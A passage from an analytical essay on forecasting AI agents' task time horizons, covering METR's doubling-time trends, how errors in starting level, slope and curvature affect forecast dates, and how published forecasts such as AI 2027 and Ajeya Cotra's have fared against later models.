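| 50% horizon, separate curves | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
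| 80% horizon, separate curves | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 50% horizon, same steepness | 37 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes | 3.5 months |

The benchmark trend comes from OpenAI's own version of the Epoch index, which has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article. At five points per doubling, that is a doubling every 3.7 months. On this comparison, the gap at 80% doubles about every five months, as Naam's argument requires. At 50%, it doubles about every 14 months. With a shared steepness, it doesn't grow.

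The 80% estimate of 16 minutes is the most fragile because it is far below the length of the shortest tasks used here. It would be 29 minutes if the October rates had been 47% and 33% instead of 46% and 35%. OpenAI's results on shorter tasks should give a better estimate. Naam may be right that the 80% horizon has barely moved, but even if he is, the cause might not be a lack of progress on long tasks.

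Suppose any model would fail 10% of requests because they are impossible or leave out essential information. To succeed on 80% of all requests, a model must then succeed on 89% of the rest. At a steepness of 1, its 80% horizon across all requests is an eighth of its 50% horizon on the feasible ones. If the impossible or incomplete share is 15%, it is a sixteenth. A constant share lowers the 80% horizon without slowing its growth, but a rise from 10% to 15% halves the horizon, cancelling one doubling. Naam's adjustment for such requests therefore has to be right for each month, not just on average.

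Researchers might well send vaguer and more ambitious requests as they come to trust their agents, which would hide some of the progress. A shift in the mix of work could also exaggerate progress. OpenAI's September report found especially large increases in the use of agents for technical help and for monitoring training runs, two of the tasks they do best. If a quarter of tasks are monitoring and the rest are code for running models, the success rates above give an average of 39%. If half are monitoring, the average rises to 52% even if the agents haven't improved. METR gives every model the same tasks, so its trend doesn't have this problem. To compare the slopes fairly, OpenAI would have to run old and new models on one fixed sample of its researchers' requests.

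The 50% success horizon is a work week on METR's tasks and 2 hours 13 minutes on OpenAI's. That is a factor of 18, close to the 20 that Lifland assumed in 2025. The two factors agree partly by luck, because METR and OpenAI count success very differently and Lifland's conversion was for projects lasting months or years. If the factor stays near 20, a ten-year threshold on METR's tasks will still correspond to six months of real work. If it doubles every 14 months, six months of real work will correspond to a 20-year horizon by the end of 2027 and a 40-year horizon by early 2029, so a forecaster who keeps the threshold at ten years will predict too early a date.

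## How large is the error when a forecast models only the slope?

Thresholds that differ by a factor of 80 are 6.3 doublings apart. That is 44 months of progress if the horizon doubles every seven months, and 25 months if it doubles every four. A mistake about today's horizon shifts the date in the same way, while a mistake about the doubling time grows with every doubling still to come. To compare such errors, it helps to split the horizon into parts:

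log₂ *H*(*t*) = *a* + *b* × *t* + *C*(*t*) + *S*(*t*) + *e*(*t*)

Here *a* is the level at the start of the forecast and *b* is the slope. *C*(*t*) is the number of doublings that curvature has added by time *t*, *S*(*t*) is the number that sudden steps have added, and *e*(*t*) is noise. A forecaster who models only the slope picks a starting level *â* and a slope *b̂*, and draws the line *â* + *b̂* × *t*. Subtracting that line from the actual path gives the error in doublings:

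*E*(*t*) = (*a* − *â*) + (*b* − *b̂*) × *t* + *C*(*t*) + *S*(*t*) + *e*(*t*)

Suppose the forecast line is still *E* doublings below the threshold when the actual horizon reaches it. The line rises one doubling every *D̂* months, the doubling time the forecaster assumed, so the forecast date is *E* × *D̂* months too late. If *E* is negative, the forecast date is too early.

If the starting horizon is wrong by a factor of ten, or 3.3 doublings, the forecast date moves by 23 months with a seven-month doubling time and by 13 months with a four-month one. Kwa and colleagues relied on this when they wrote that, even if their measurements were off by a factor of ten, AI agents would within a decade be doing many software tasks that take days or weeks. Omitting a one-time jump in the horizon has the same kind of effect on the forecast, starting on the day of the jump.

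Errors in the starting level are usually smaller than tenfold. In January, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. At 131 days per doubling, a forecast that starts from the central estimate is six months too early if the true horizon is at the bottom of the interval, and nine months too late if it is at the top. Two months later, METR (2026) judged that the choice of tasks often changes a horizon by a factor of two in either direction, which equals 4.3 months of progress at the same rate.

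### Which error is largest after one, two and three years

The table shows how many doublings the actual horizon is above the forecast when a forecaster makes a single mistake. A minus sign means the actual horizon is lower.

| Mistake | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting horizon half the true one | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Doubling time of 131 days assumed, really 107 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
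| Doubling time of 7 months assumed, really 4 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Straight line assumed, really *r* = 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 7.3 |
| Straight line assumed, really *r* = 1.1 | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.8 | −1.8 |

The last two rows assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months. The second row uses the lower end of METR's interval for the trend since 2023, so it represents ordinary sampling error.

A forecast that assumes seven months per doubling when the true figure is four falls behind by 1/4 − 1/7, or 0.107, of a doubling every month. This error exceeds a twofold error in the starting horizon after a little more than nine months and a tenfold error after 31. The sampling error in the second row takes 19 months to exceed the twofold error. The error from omitting an *r* of 0.9 is small in the first year but becomes the largest in the table after about 28 months. The starting level therefore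 matters most when forecasting next spring's models, but the shape of the curve matters more by 2030.

When forecasting capability on a fixed date, ignoring an *r* of 0.9 causes a much larger error than ignoring an *r* of 1.1. The reverse is true when forecasting the date a fixed threshold will be reached. A straight-line forecast for Lifland's 20,000-hour horizon is 36 months too late if *r* is 0.9, but 95 months too early if *r* is 1.1, because the last few doublings take so long when growth is slowing.

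Errors in the starting level and the slope can also cancel for a while. If a forecaster starts one doubling too high and assumes a doubling time of seven months when the true one is four, the forecast is right after about nine months. After two years it is 1.6 doublings too low. Accuracy in the first year is therefore weak evidence that the slope is right.

### How a step or a curve changes the fitted slope

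The discussion so far covers each mistake separately. In practice, when a forecaster leaves a step or a curve out of the model, the data still contain it, and the fitted line partly reflects it. The table shows two invented series, each with five models released six months apart. It counts doublings from the first model's horizon, which is 15 minutes in both series.

| Month of release | Steady growth with a step | Steady acceleration |
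|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 12 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 18 | 4 | 2.7 |
| 24 | 5 | 4.0 |

In the middle column, the horizon doubles every six months, with one extra doubling between months 12 and 18. In the right-hand column, the number of doublings per six months instead rises by 0.2 each period.

The release dates fall −12, −6, 0, 6 and 12 months from the middle of the record, and the squares of these distances add up to 360. The slope of the fitted line is the sum of each distance multiplied by its number of doublings, divided by 360. For the series with the step, that sum is −6 + 24 + 60 = 78, so the slope is 78/360 doublings per month, or one doubling every 4.6 months. Without the step, the sum would have been 60 and the doubling time six months. The step contributed the other 18, although it is not evidence of the pace of later progress.

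For the accelerating series, the sum is −4.2 + 16.2 + 48 = 60, so the fitted doubling time is six months. But between the last two models, the horizon was already doubling every 4.6 months.

Both lines appear to fit very well, with an R² of 0.98 for the step and 0.99 for the curve. Two years after the last model, the line through the step predicts a horizon of 294 hours, more than twice the true figure of 128. The line through the curve predicts 56 hours, less than a tenth of the true figure of 588.

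The general rule for the bias is the regression formula with the omitted part in place of the data:

bias in *b* = Σ(*d*ᵢ − *d̄*) × omittedᵢ / Σ(*d*ᵢ − *d̄*)²

A step in the middle of a long, evenly covered record adds 1.5 times the step's size, divided by the record's length, to the fitted slope. A one-doubling step therefore adds 0.25 doublings a year to a slope fitted over six years, and 1.5 doublings a year to one fitted over a single year. If the trend is quadratic, the fitted slope equals the true pace at the middle of the record, so it is out of date by half the record's length.

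The forecaster therefore faces a tradeoff in how long a record to use. A short record keeps the slope up to date if growth is accelerating, but it makes any step look like a large change of pace. Using a longer record reduces the effect of a step, but the estimated slope then lags behind the current one if the trend is curved.

### Starting from the line or from the latest record

A forecaster who has chosen a slope still has to choose a starting point. If the newest model lies one doubling above the fitted line, starting from that model instead of the line makes every forecast date one doubling time earlier.

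Which start is better depends on why models stray from the line. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, compared two answers using the historical costs of 53 technologies. In a regression like METR's, each deviation from the line is temporary. In a random walk with drift, each observation builds on the one before, so every surprise is permanent. With *y* for the logarithm of the measured quantity and *n* for the new surprise, the random walk is

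*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *b* + *n*ₜ

The line is the best starting point for a forecast under the regression, because the latest deviation from it does not help predict the next one. The random walk makes the latest value the best starting point, and the past line is then useful only for estimating *b*.

Farmer and Lafond made forecasts from past dates and compared them with the costs that followed. Starting from the latest value made the forecasts more accurate on average, especially over short periods. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless.

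The random walk also implies much larger errors. If the shocks have a standard deviation of *K*, and the forecaster estimates the drift from *m* past changes, the variance of the error after *τ* further steps is

*K*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The *τ* term comes from the accumulation of new shocks, and the *τ*²/*m* term from error in the estimated drift. With 11 models released three months apart and shocks of half a doubling, the 95% interval two years ahead extends 1.8 doublings in each direction if the shocks are temporary, as calculated earlier for the regression. If the shocks are permanent, it extends 4.3 doublings in each direction, a factor of about 20.

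METR's series probably contains both lasting and temporary gains. The gain from training a much larger model tends to last, but an apparent gain doesn't if it arises because the task suite happens to suit one model. Costs are also far easier to measure than time horizons, so the result from the 53 technologies doesn't apply directly to METR's series. Farmer and Lafond found signs that a surprise in one year tends to be followed by another in the same direction. Measurement error has the opposite effect, because when one model tests too high, the next model's gain looks too small.

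A sensible compromise is to start the forecast between the trend line and the record. If lasting changes account for about half of the scatter, and the newest model is one doubling above the line, the forecast should start roughly half a doubling above the line. Starting at the record itself is harder to justify when the forecaster picked that model because it had the highest score.

### When the dates or the tests shift

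METR plots models by release date, but companies finish them earlier. Lifland and Jurkovic allowed for this in the *AI 2027* forecast by subtracting a median of 1.2 months, with an 80% interval from a week to six months. At their doubling time of 4.5 months, the median adjustment raises the level by about a quarter of a doubling. If the delay between finishing and releasing a model is constant, the slope doesn't change.

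If the delay between training and release shrinks, the slope looks steeper than it is. The original forecast mentioned a rumour that OpenAI had released GPT-4 seven months after its pre-training, the main stage of training, while xAI's Grok 3 came out after about one month. Lifland and Jurkovic counted this as a reason to expect faster-than-exponential growth. titotal pointed out that it is instead a reason to think recent progress has been slower than it looks on the chart, and Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

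Suppose a company releases a series of models over 24 months, and the delay between finishing a model and releasing it falls from seven months to one. The company therefore finished the first and last models 30 months apart. If the horizon doubled every 4.5 months by release date, it doubled only every 5.6 months by completion date. The delay can't fall below zero, so it must eventually stop shrinking. New releases then follow the slower pace, and a forecast that extends the 4.5-month trend is 1.1 doublings too high after two years.

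The real correction would be smaller because, as titotal says, GPT-4 probably improved during those seven months. The correction would reverse if companies began to hold finished models back for longer, because the public trend would then look flatter than actual progress.

Changing the test suite can also change the slope of the trend. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) compared the horizons of seven models that METR had measured on both its original suite and the January 2026 one, by regressing the logarithms of the new horizons on those of the old. The regression slope would be 1 if the new suite had multiplied every horizon by the same factor. It was 1.21 (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39), so two models one doubling apart on the old suite are about 1.2 doublings apart on the new one.

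For models since 2023, dividing the old doubling time of 165 days by the slope of 1.21 gives 137 days, close to the 131 that METR reported. Most of the apparent speedup between the two suites is therefore a stretch in the scale. However, the slope is based on only seven models, and dropping a single model can shift it to between 1.13 and 1.28. Costa calculates that detecting a 10% stretch would take about 31 models measured on both suites. A stretch that small would still add more than a quarter of a doubling a year to a 131-day trend.

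### The *AI 2027* forecast, one input at a time

The April 2025 forecast is useful for comparing these errors because Lifland and Jurkovic published their inputs. The table begins with exponential growth from 15 minutes to Lifland's threshold of ten years of work, which takes 73 months without counting any help from AI research. Each row changes one input and leaves the others at their medians.

| Input | Values tried | Change in the date |
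|---|---|---|
| Starting horizon | 30 or 7.5 minutes | 4.5 months earlier or later |
| Doubling time | 2.5 or 9 months | 33 months earlier or 73 later |
| Threshold | 1 month or 1,200 years | 31 months earlier or later |
| Difficulty factor *r* | 0.9 or 1.1 | 36 months earlier or 95 later |
| Time to become cheap and fast | 0.5 or 30 months, instead of 4 | 3.5 months earlier or 26 later |
| Lead of unreleased models | 6 or 0.25 months, instead of 1.2 | 5 months earlier or 1 later |

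The twofold error in the starting horizon is an assumption for comparison. The two values of *r* are the forecast's alternatives to purely exponential growth, and the other ranges are Lifland's 80% intervals.

titotal objected that the simulation started every run at exactly 15 minutes, although METR's own chart shows wide error bars. That is true, but it matters little here. The threshold enters the formula in the same place as the starting horizon, and its interval spans almost 14 doublings, so one more doubling of uncertainty would barely widen the forecast.

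The objection to a fixed *r* is stronger. Adding a spread around the same central value mostly makes the early dates earlier and the late dates later, so the median shows little of the effect. Lifland's median moved by only one month when *r* was later allowed to vary.

The row for cost and speed comes from the definition of a superhuman coder, which has to work 30 times faster and more cheaply than a company's best engineers. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated from past price trends that this would take 6.9 months, then cut the estimate roughly in half because METR's agents were already perhaps five to ten times cheaper than people and about five times faster. The resulting distribution is very lopsided, with a median of four months and a mean of almost 14. As titotal notes, the median total of several delays like this is longer than the sum of their medians, so a calculation that uses only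 medians will come out too early.

None of these inputs caused the forecast's best-documented mistake, which was in the code for research speedups. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that AI was already speeding up algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.1 and, in Lifland's estimate, would speed it up by 8.5 by the time the superhuman coder arrived. In between, they wanted the gain above 1 to grow exponentially, from 0.1 to 7.5. If *x* is the share of the necessary progress already made, the multiplier should have been

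1 + 0.1 × 75^*x*

The code instead made the whole multiplier grow exponentially:

1.1 × 7.7^*x*

Both formulas start at 1.1 and end at 8.5, so checking the endpoints would not have revealed the problem. At the halfway point, the correct formula gives 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. In the model, half of progress comes from algorithms and half from computing power, and AI speeds up only the algorithmic half. The overall pace at the halfway point should therefore have been 1.4 times the 2024 pace, but the simulation ran at twice the 2024 pace.

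Over the whole forecast, progress that would take 60 months at the 2024 pace takes 39 months with the right formula and 31 with the wrong one, a difference of eight months. These figures exclude a slowdown that the simulation adds around 2029. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that the error shifts the model's median by about nine months, the time two doublings take at their starting pace.

titotal had come across the symptom by running the simulation backwards. In 2022, the multiplier was about 0.6, which would mean that AI tools had been slowing researchers down. Yet Jurkovic's own estimate was that they had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster. With the right formula, the multiplier approaches 1 in the past and never drops below it.

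In May 2025, Lifland had already published a breakdown of the changes to the model, which together moved the median from August 2027 to February 2029. A better treatment of diminishing returns in software research had the largest effect, adding 13 months. The model also began to allow for uncertainty about the share of AI progress that comes from software, which added three months, and raised its central estimate of that share from 50% to 55%, which took off one month. New schedules for the growth of staff and computing power did not change the median. The two changes to the growth curve added five months and one month, so the separate effects add up to 21 months, although the total shift was 18. Lifland estimated each effect from a separate set of 5,000 simulations and warned that the estimates were not accurate to within a month or two.

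The two biggest corrections, of 13 and 9 months, both concern how research speeds up as AI improves. A forecaster can't read that from METR's chart, so an error analysis of the horizons alone would not have revealed either correction.

### Testing forecasts on past data

Kwa and colleagues ran a similar breakdown for their forecast of a one-month horizon. They varied one source of error at a time, such as the choice of tasks, the choice of models, the weighting or the recorded human times, and recalculated the date 10,000 times for each. Together, these errors produced only the two-year interval around their mid-2029 estimate. When they replaced the long-run trend with the one for 2024 and 2025, half the probability fell in late 2026 or 2027, so changing the slope moved the date by about as much as the width of the interval.

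Such a breakdown shows how sensitive a forecast is, but measuring its error requires later data. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They took the trend in frontier models up to the start of September 2024, extended it, and compared it with the following year's data. The forecast was slightly too low. They had chosen the date to make the test as hard as possible, just before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Every record-setting model after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

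Based on the table of mistakes, we would expect a small error after one year even if the slope had changed a lot. Looking back over the full record, Ho and colleagues found a break in April 2024, after which scores rose 1.95 times as fast. By their conversion to METR's scale, the horizon went from 1.9 doublings a year to 3.7. A forecaster who had kept to the earlier slope would fall 1.8 doublings further behind every year.

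Predicting from something other than the date might reduce such errors. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) fitted curves to earlier models and tested them on later ones, across six benchmarks. The typical error was 0.146, on a scale from 0 to 1, when predicting scores from release dates. It fell to 0.102 when predicting from training compute, and to 0.068 when predicting from a general capability score based on the other benchmarks.

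That comparison overstates the capability score's advantage, because Pimpale and colleagues used the later models' actual scores on the other benchmarks, which nobody has in advance. A forecaster would first have to predict the capability score, probably from a trend over time, which would bring back part of the error. The test also included ordinary models as well as record-setting ones. A small, cheap model can come out long after a much better one, so the release date was bound to be a poor predictor.

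Evidence from other technologies also suggests that adding inputs to a forecast may not improve it much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts based on the date with forecasts based on how much of a product people have made. In the vast majority of cases, both missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. This is expected when production grows steadily, because the two methods then give nearly the same forecast. Compute has grown steadily throughout METR's series, so a compute-based forecast should beat a date-based one mainly when that growth changes. Outsiders have little data to test this with, because only seven of the 62 AI systems in Costa's audit had both a public estimate of training compute and a METR horizon.

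Forecasters could instead watch for changes in slope and redraw the line when they find one. Ho and colleagues simulated this with artificial data. Their method usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also detected an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none. Wrongly doubling the slope of a 131-day trend makes the forecast wrong by 2.8 doublings after a year, the same error as missing a real doubling of the pace. Even if the method caught every true acceleration, an alarm would probably be false unless the forecaster had put the chance of an acceleration above about 28% before the alarm.

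## How have the published forecasts fared?

METR published its first trend line in March 2025, along with a faster alternative, and both can be checked against the models released since then. The table extends two lines from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50-minute horizon in February 2025. One doubles every seven months, METR's long-run figure, and the other every 3.5 months, the figure METR gave at the time for models released since 2024.

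| Model | Seven-month line | 3.5-month line | METR's 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 1 hour 25 minutes | 2 hours 25 minutes | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2 hours | 4 hours 55 minutes | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 2 hours 35 minutes | 7 hours 55 minutes | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 hours 10 minutes | 11 hours 45 minutes | apparently above 16 hours |

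The line with a seven-month doubling time was too low by 0.7 doublings in August 2025, 1.2 in November and 2.2 the following February. The gap kept growing, so the slope was too shallow; a wrong starting level would have left the gap constant. The faster line was almost exactly right through 2025 but 0.6 doublings too low for Opus 4.6. That last gap may only reflect a change METR had made to its task suite by then, which by itself raised GPT-5's measured horizon by 0.6 doublings.

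Kwa and colleagues had too few recent models to trust a shorter doubling time, and the three-month doubling time they got from 2024 models alone would have predicted a horizon almost two hours longer than Opus 4.5's. Their headline forecast, a one-month horizon in mid-2029, can't be checked yet, but the date looks too late. If the work week reported from METR's November 2026 update is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, models reached it 18 months earlier than the seven-month line would have predicted. The 3.5-month line would have predicted 52 hours by the time of that update.

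### The *AI 2027* curve

Early critics of *AI 2027* thought its curve was much too steep. When GPT-5 came out, tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, up from 20 for the previous record holders. A commenter replied that the superexponential line on the *AI 2027* graph reached four hours by the end of 2025, and did not expect any model to reach eight times GPT-5's horizon that year.

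No model reached the graph's year-end value on time. Even Opus 4.6, in February 2026, had an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes. But Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, at four hours, so it reached the graph's year-end value a little over three months late.

The line on the graph was also steeper than Lifland and Jurkovic's own central inputs imply. Those inputs are a 15-minute starting horizon, a first doubling of 4.5 months and an *r* of 0.9, which give a horizon of about an hour and a quarter at the end of 2025. The next table compares METR's 80% horizons with the horizons those inputs give under each of the forecast's three growth shapes.

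| Model | *r* = 0.9 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.1 | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33 minutes | 32 minutes | 32 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95 minutes | 82 minutes | 74 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 141 minutes | 111 minutes | 95 minutes | 240 minutes |

The forecasts from all three shapes were too high in February and too low in April. Mythos Preview therefore looks like a one-time jump or a lucky draw of tasks, and is weak evidence about which shape is right. In April the three forecasts were still only 0.6 of a doubling apart, which is less than the uncertainty in 80% horizons of about a factor of two.

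Naam's criticism of the published graph is more accurate for late 2026. Naam read the graph as predicting that AI would by now complete tasks that take people months, but capability-index scores imply an 80% horizon of about nine hours. If "months" means at least 167 hours, the graph is more than four doublings too high. Before any speedup from AI research, the central inputs give 12 hours for November 2026 at *r* = 0.9 and between five and six hours at *r* = 1. Nine hours falls within that range, so the central inputs have been fairly accurate, and the graph exaggerated the forecast they produce.

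### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest 50% horizon on METR's software tasks would be 24 hours at the end of the year. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40. She explains her reasoning in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026). Opus 4.5 held the record at the time, with a horizon of about five hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, and at that pace the record would have reached somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. Recent growth might have been faster, so she raised her median to 24.

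Her three figures of 15, 24 and 40 hours correspond to doubling times of 8.1, 5.7 and 4.3 months. METR's trend since 2023 on the original suite, a doubling every 165 days, would have given 26 hours, so her median was reasonable given the data she had. Two weeks later METR moved to the new suite, where the doubling time over the same period was 131 days. At that pace, Opus 4.5's horizon would reach 40 hours, her 80th percentile, by the end of December.

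Opus 4.6 followed within weeks, with an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra distrusted the exact number because its interval was very wide, so she looked at results on the longest tasks. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Outside the suite, agents had written a browser and a C compiler from very precise specifications, work that would take a person weeks or months. With ten months of the year left, she no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks in December. She now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours, if METR could measure one.

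To grow from 12 hours to 100 by the end of the year, the time horizon would have to double every 108 days. That is faster than METR's trend since 2023, a doubling every 131 days, which would bring the horizon to only 68 hours. Cotra argued for faster growth partly on the grounds that longer projects are easier to divide. People can't usefully split up the work of debugging a single failing test, but a month-long project divides fairly well, and a project of several person-years is nearly always divided. Planned Obsolescence describes most large software projects as "a bunch of few-week tasks in a trenchcoat".

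In the extreme version of this argument, an agent that reliably completes 80-hour tasks can make progress on a project of any size. Some agents would divide up the work while others carried it out and kept records. Cotra doubted that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project into parts that workers could do without the wider context might take two months. Agents are cheap to run and don't tire of tedious work, though, so they can document far more than human teams do.

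Her colleague Tom Cunningham had suggested measuring a task's difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need to complete it. For tasks of up to about 20 hours, a team takes about as long as one person. On longer tasks the two times may diverge, and a horizon measured in one person's hours could then start growing superexponentially because of the unit of measurement, even if progress measured in team time stayed steady.

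If 40 hours is right for November, Cotra's January median was 0.7 of a doubling too low, and the result landed on her 80th percentile. The error came mostly from the growth rate she assumed. Her revised forecast looks 1.3 doublings too high, though the new tasks aren't the ones she was forecasting. That overshoot is about what one would expect from updating on a single record that happened to measure high. Barry's better-supported estimate of eight hours for Opus 4.6, extended at 131 days per doubling, reaches 46 hours by the end of December.

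Cotra had also put a 10% probability on AI fully automating AI research and development by the end of 2026. Other forecasters, including some with generally shorter timelines than hers, told her this seemed high. After Opus 4.6, she again thought 10% was about right, since she knew of no solid trend that ruled out full automation by then. She considered it much more likely over the following three to five years.

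### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

The *AI 2027* group has revised its dates several times and changed its milestones, so the rows below aren't strictly comparable. The "superhuman AI researcher" milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI, which is a harder test than automating coding.

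| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | – | August 2027 (model) |
| May 2025 | Superhuman coder | – | February 2029 (model) |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The shifts of May and December 2025 came mostly from changes to the model, not from new measurements.

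In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier. It gives three reasons: METR's new task suite; results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6; and revised parameters, including a cut in Lifland's estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.5.

By a rough calculation, the shorter doubling time accounts for about four-fifths of Kokotajlo's revision and the lower threshold for the rest. Starting from Opus 4.6's 70 minutes, with the model's default *r* of 0.92 and a 5.5-month doubling time, the horizon reaches three years after 44 months, in late 2029. Cutting the doubling time to four months brings that date forward by 12 months, and lowering the threshold to one year brings it forward by fewer than three more, to mid-2028. Both dates match Kokotajlo's published ones, but the match is partly luck because the calculation ignores changes in compute and research speed.

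It is less clear that the slope changed because AI had sped up. METR's change of task suite alone cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 5.4 months to 4.3, almost the same cut that Kokotajlo and Lifland made. Costa's comparison suggests that much of that difference comes from a stretch in the scale. So the April revision was a response to data, but much of the change in the data came from METR's change of tasks.

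In its August update, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates slightly earlier and changed its method again. It now extrapolated the leading AI company's revenue as well as time horizons and coding uplift. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, but the group expected a slowdown and assumed five- to sevenfold growth.

The uplift calculation depends on how one treats the jump that came with Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff surveys put uplift at 1.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and at 4 with Mythos Preview, seven months later. Uplift minus one therefore rose twelvefold, doubling every two months. However, Mythos Preview was well above Anthropic's usual trend, and correcting for that lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used five months, partly out of deference to colleagues. If uplift is 2 in August 2026, it reaches Kokotajlo's threshold of 20 in spring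 2027 with a doubling time of two months, in late 2027 with 3.5 months and in May 2028 with five.

Kokotajlo found it striking that all three methods gave similar dates, and became slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the same people guessed the inputs for each method and all three run through one model with the same assumptions about compute and research. Lifland had also seen results from a simple version of the uplift calculation before choosing his own inputs, and the group acknowledges that its existing views may have influenced its choices.

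Lifland has usually forecast later dates than his models produce. His 2025 model gave a date of December 2028 for the superhuman coder, while his own median was 2030. In August 2026 he wrote that 2030 looked more accurate. Three months later he expected a superhuman AI researcher, a stricter milestone, in 2027.

### Reality at 65% speed

The project also compares the pace of events with the *AI 2027* scenario. In April 2026 it estimated that events were moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, which would put the arrival of the automated coder in 2028. By August the estimate was 70% to 90%. Continuing at 75% would put the arrival in mid-2027, and 60% would put it in early 2028.

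If a milestone comes *m* months into the scenario and real progress runs at a fraction *p* of the scenario's pace, the milestone arrives after *m*/*p* months. The two August dates fit an *m* of about 20 months, counted from the scenario's publication in April 2025. With that *m*, paces from 70% to 90% give arrival dates that span six months.

Not all of the rise from 65% reflects faster progress. Between the two estimates, the group dropped its old predictions, including those for benchmark scores in mid-2025. According to a comment on tdo's post, *AI 2027* expected models to go from about 64% to 85% on a set of coding problems by the end of August 2025, and they had reached 75%. Dropping this measure, on which progress was about half as fast as predicted, raises the average. But the forecasters also now think AI was helping researchers less in early 2025 than they had assumed, which lowers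 the estimated pace.

An average over many predictions also hides large differences in their accuracy. The scenario's title for early 2026, "Coding Automation", was apt, and its estimate that China's best models would be about six months behind was close to the seven months the group now measures. Its mid-2026 chapter describes the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects, but as far as the group knows, this hasn't happened.

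### The November 2026 revision

METR's investigation at Anthropic prompted the largest change of the year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used METR's central guesses, which imply that AI now makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. In *AI 2027*, that speedup comes five months later.

Every forecaster in the group now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, had given a 50% chance of one before 2029. Lifland and colleagues wanted to publish quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought it very unlikely that any error would overturn the main conclusion.

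This revision was based on limited data. Even if AI's share of the increase is fixed at 80%, AI's own multiplier could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.1 across METR's range for the overall speedup. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) quotes a sceptic who thought METR's redacted report "is missing too much".

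Several people who follow the field closely underestimated how much AI would speed up progress, so their forecasts had the wrong slope. According to a post on the blog thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a later post on the same blog, Zvi agrees with the direction of the new dates but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

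### Surveys and markets

A Manifold market asks traders about the slope directly. In March 2026, Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* had these probabilities:

| Doubling time | Probability |
|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 18% |
| 3 to 3.5 months | 18% |
| 3.5 to 4 months | 17% |
| 4 to 4.5 months | 17% |
| 4.5 to 5.5 months | 14% |
| 5.5 to 7 months | 10% |
| Over 7 months | 5% |

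A market based on a question from AI Digest's forecasting survey will resolve to the best-fit doubling time for frontier models on December 31, 2026, calculated by the survey's method. The median was just under four months, and hardly anyone was betting on METR's original figure of seven months.

The choice of models for that fit could affect the market's result more than anything AI companies did during the year. On METR's January suite, the answer to the market's question is 6.4 months if the fit starts in 2019 and 2.9 months if it starts in 2024. Manifold also allows the result to be based on an updated suite if it is a clear successor with tasks of comparable difficulty at each length. METR's November tasks are longer and more open-ended, so traders could reasonably disagree about whether they qualify.

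Leading superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments) did worse. In early May 2026, they predicted that the longest 80% horizon at the end of the year would be three to four hours, according to gentic.news (2026), which was relaying a social media post. Mythos Preview reached that range within weeks.

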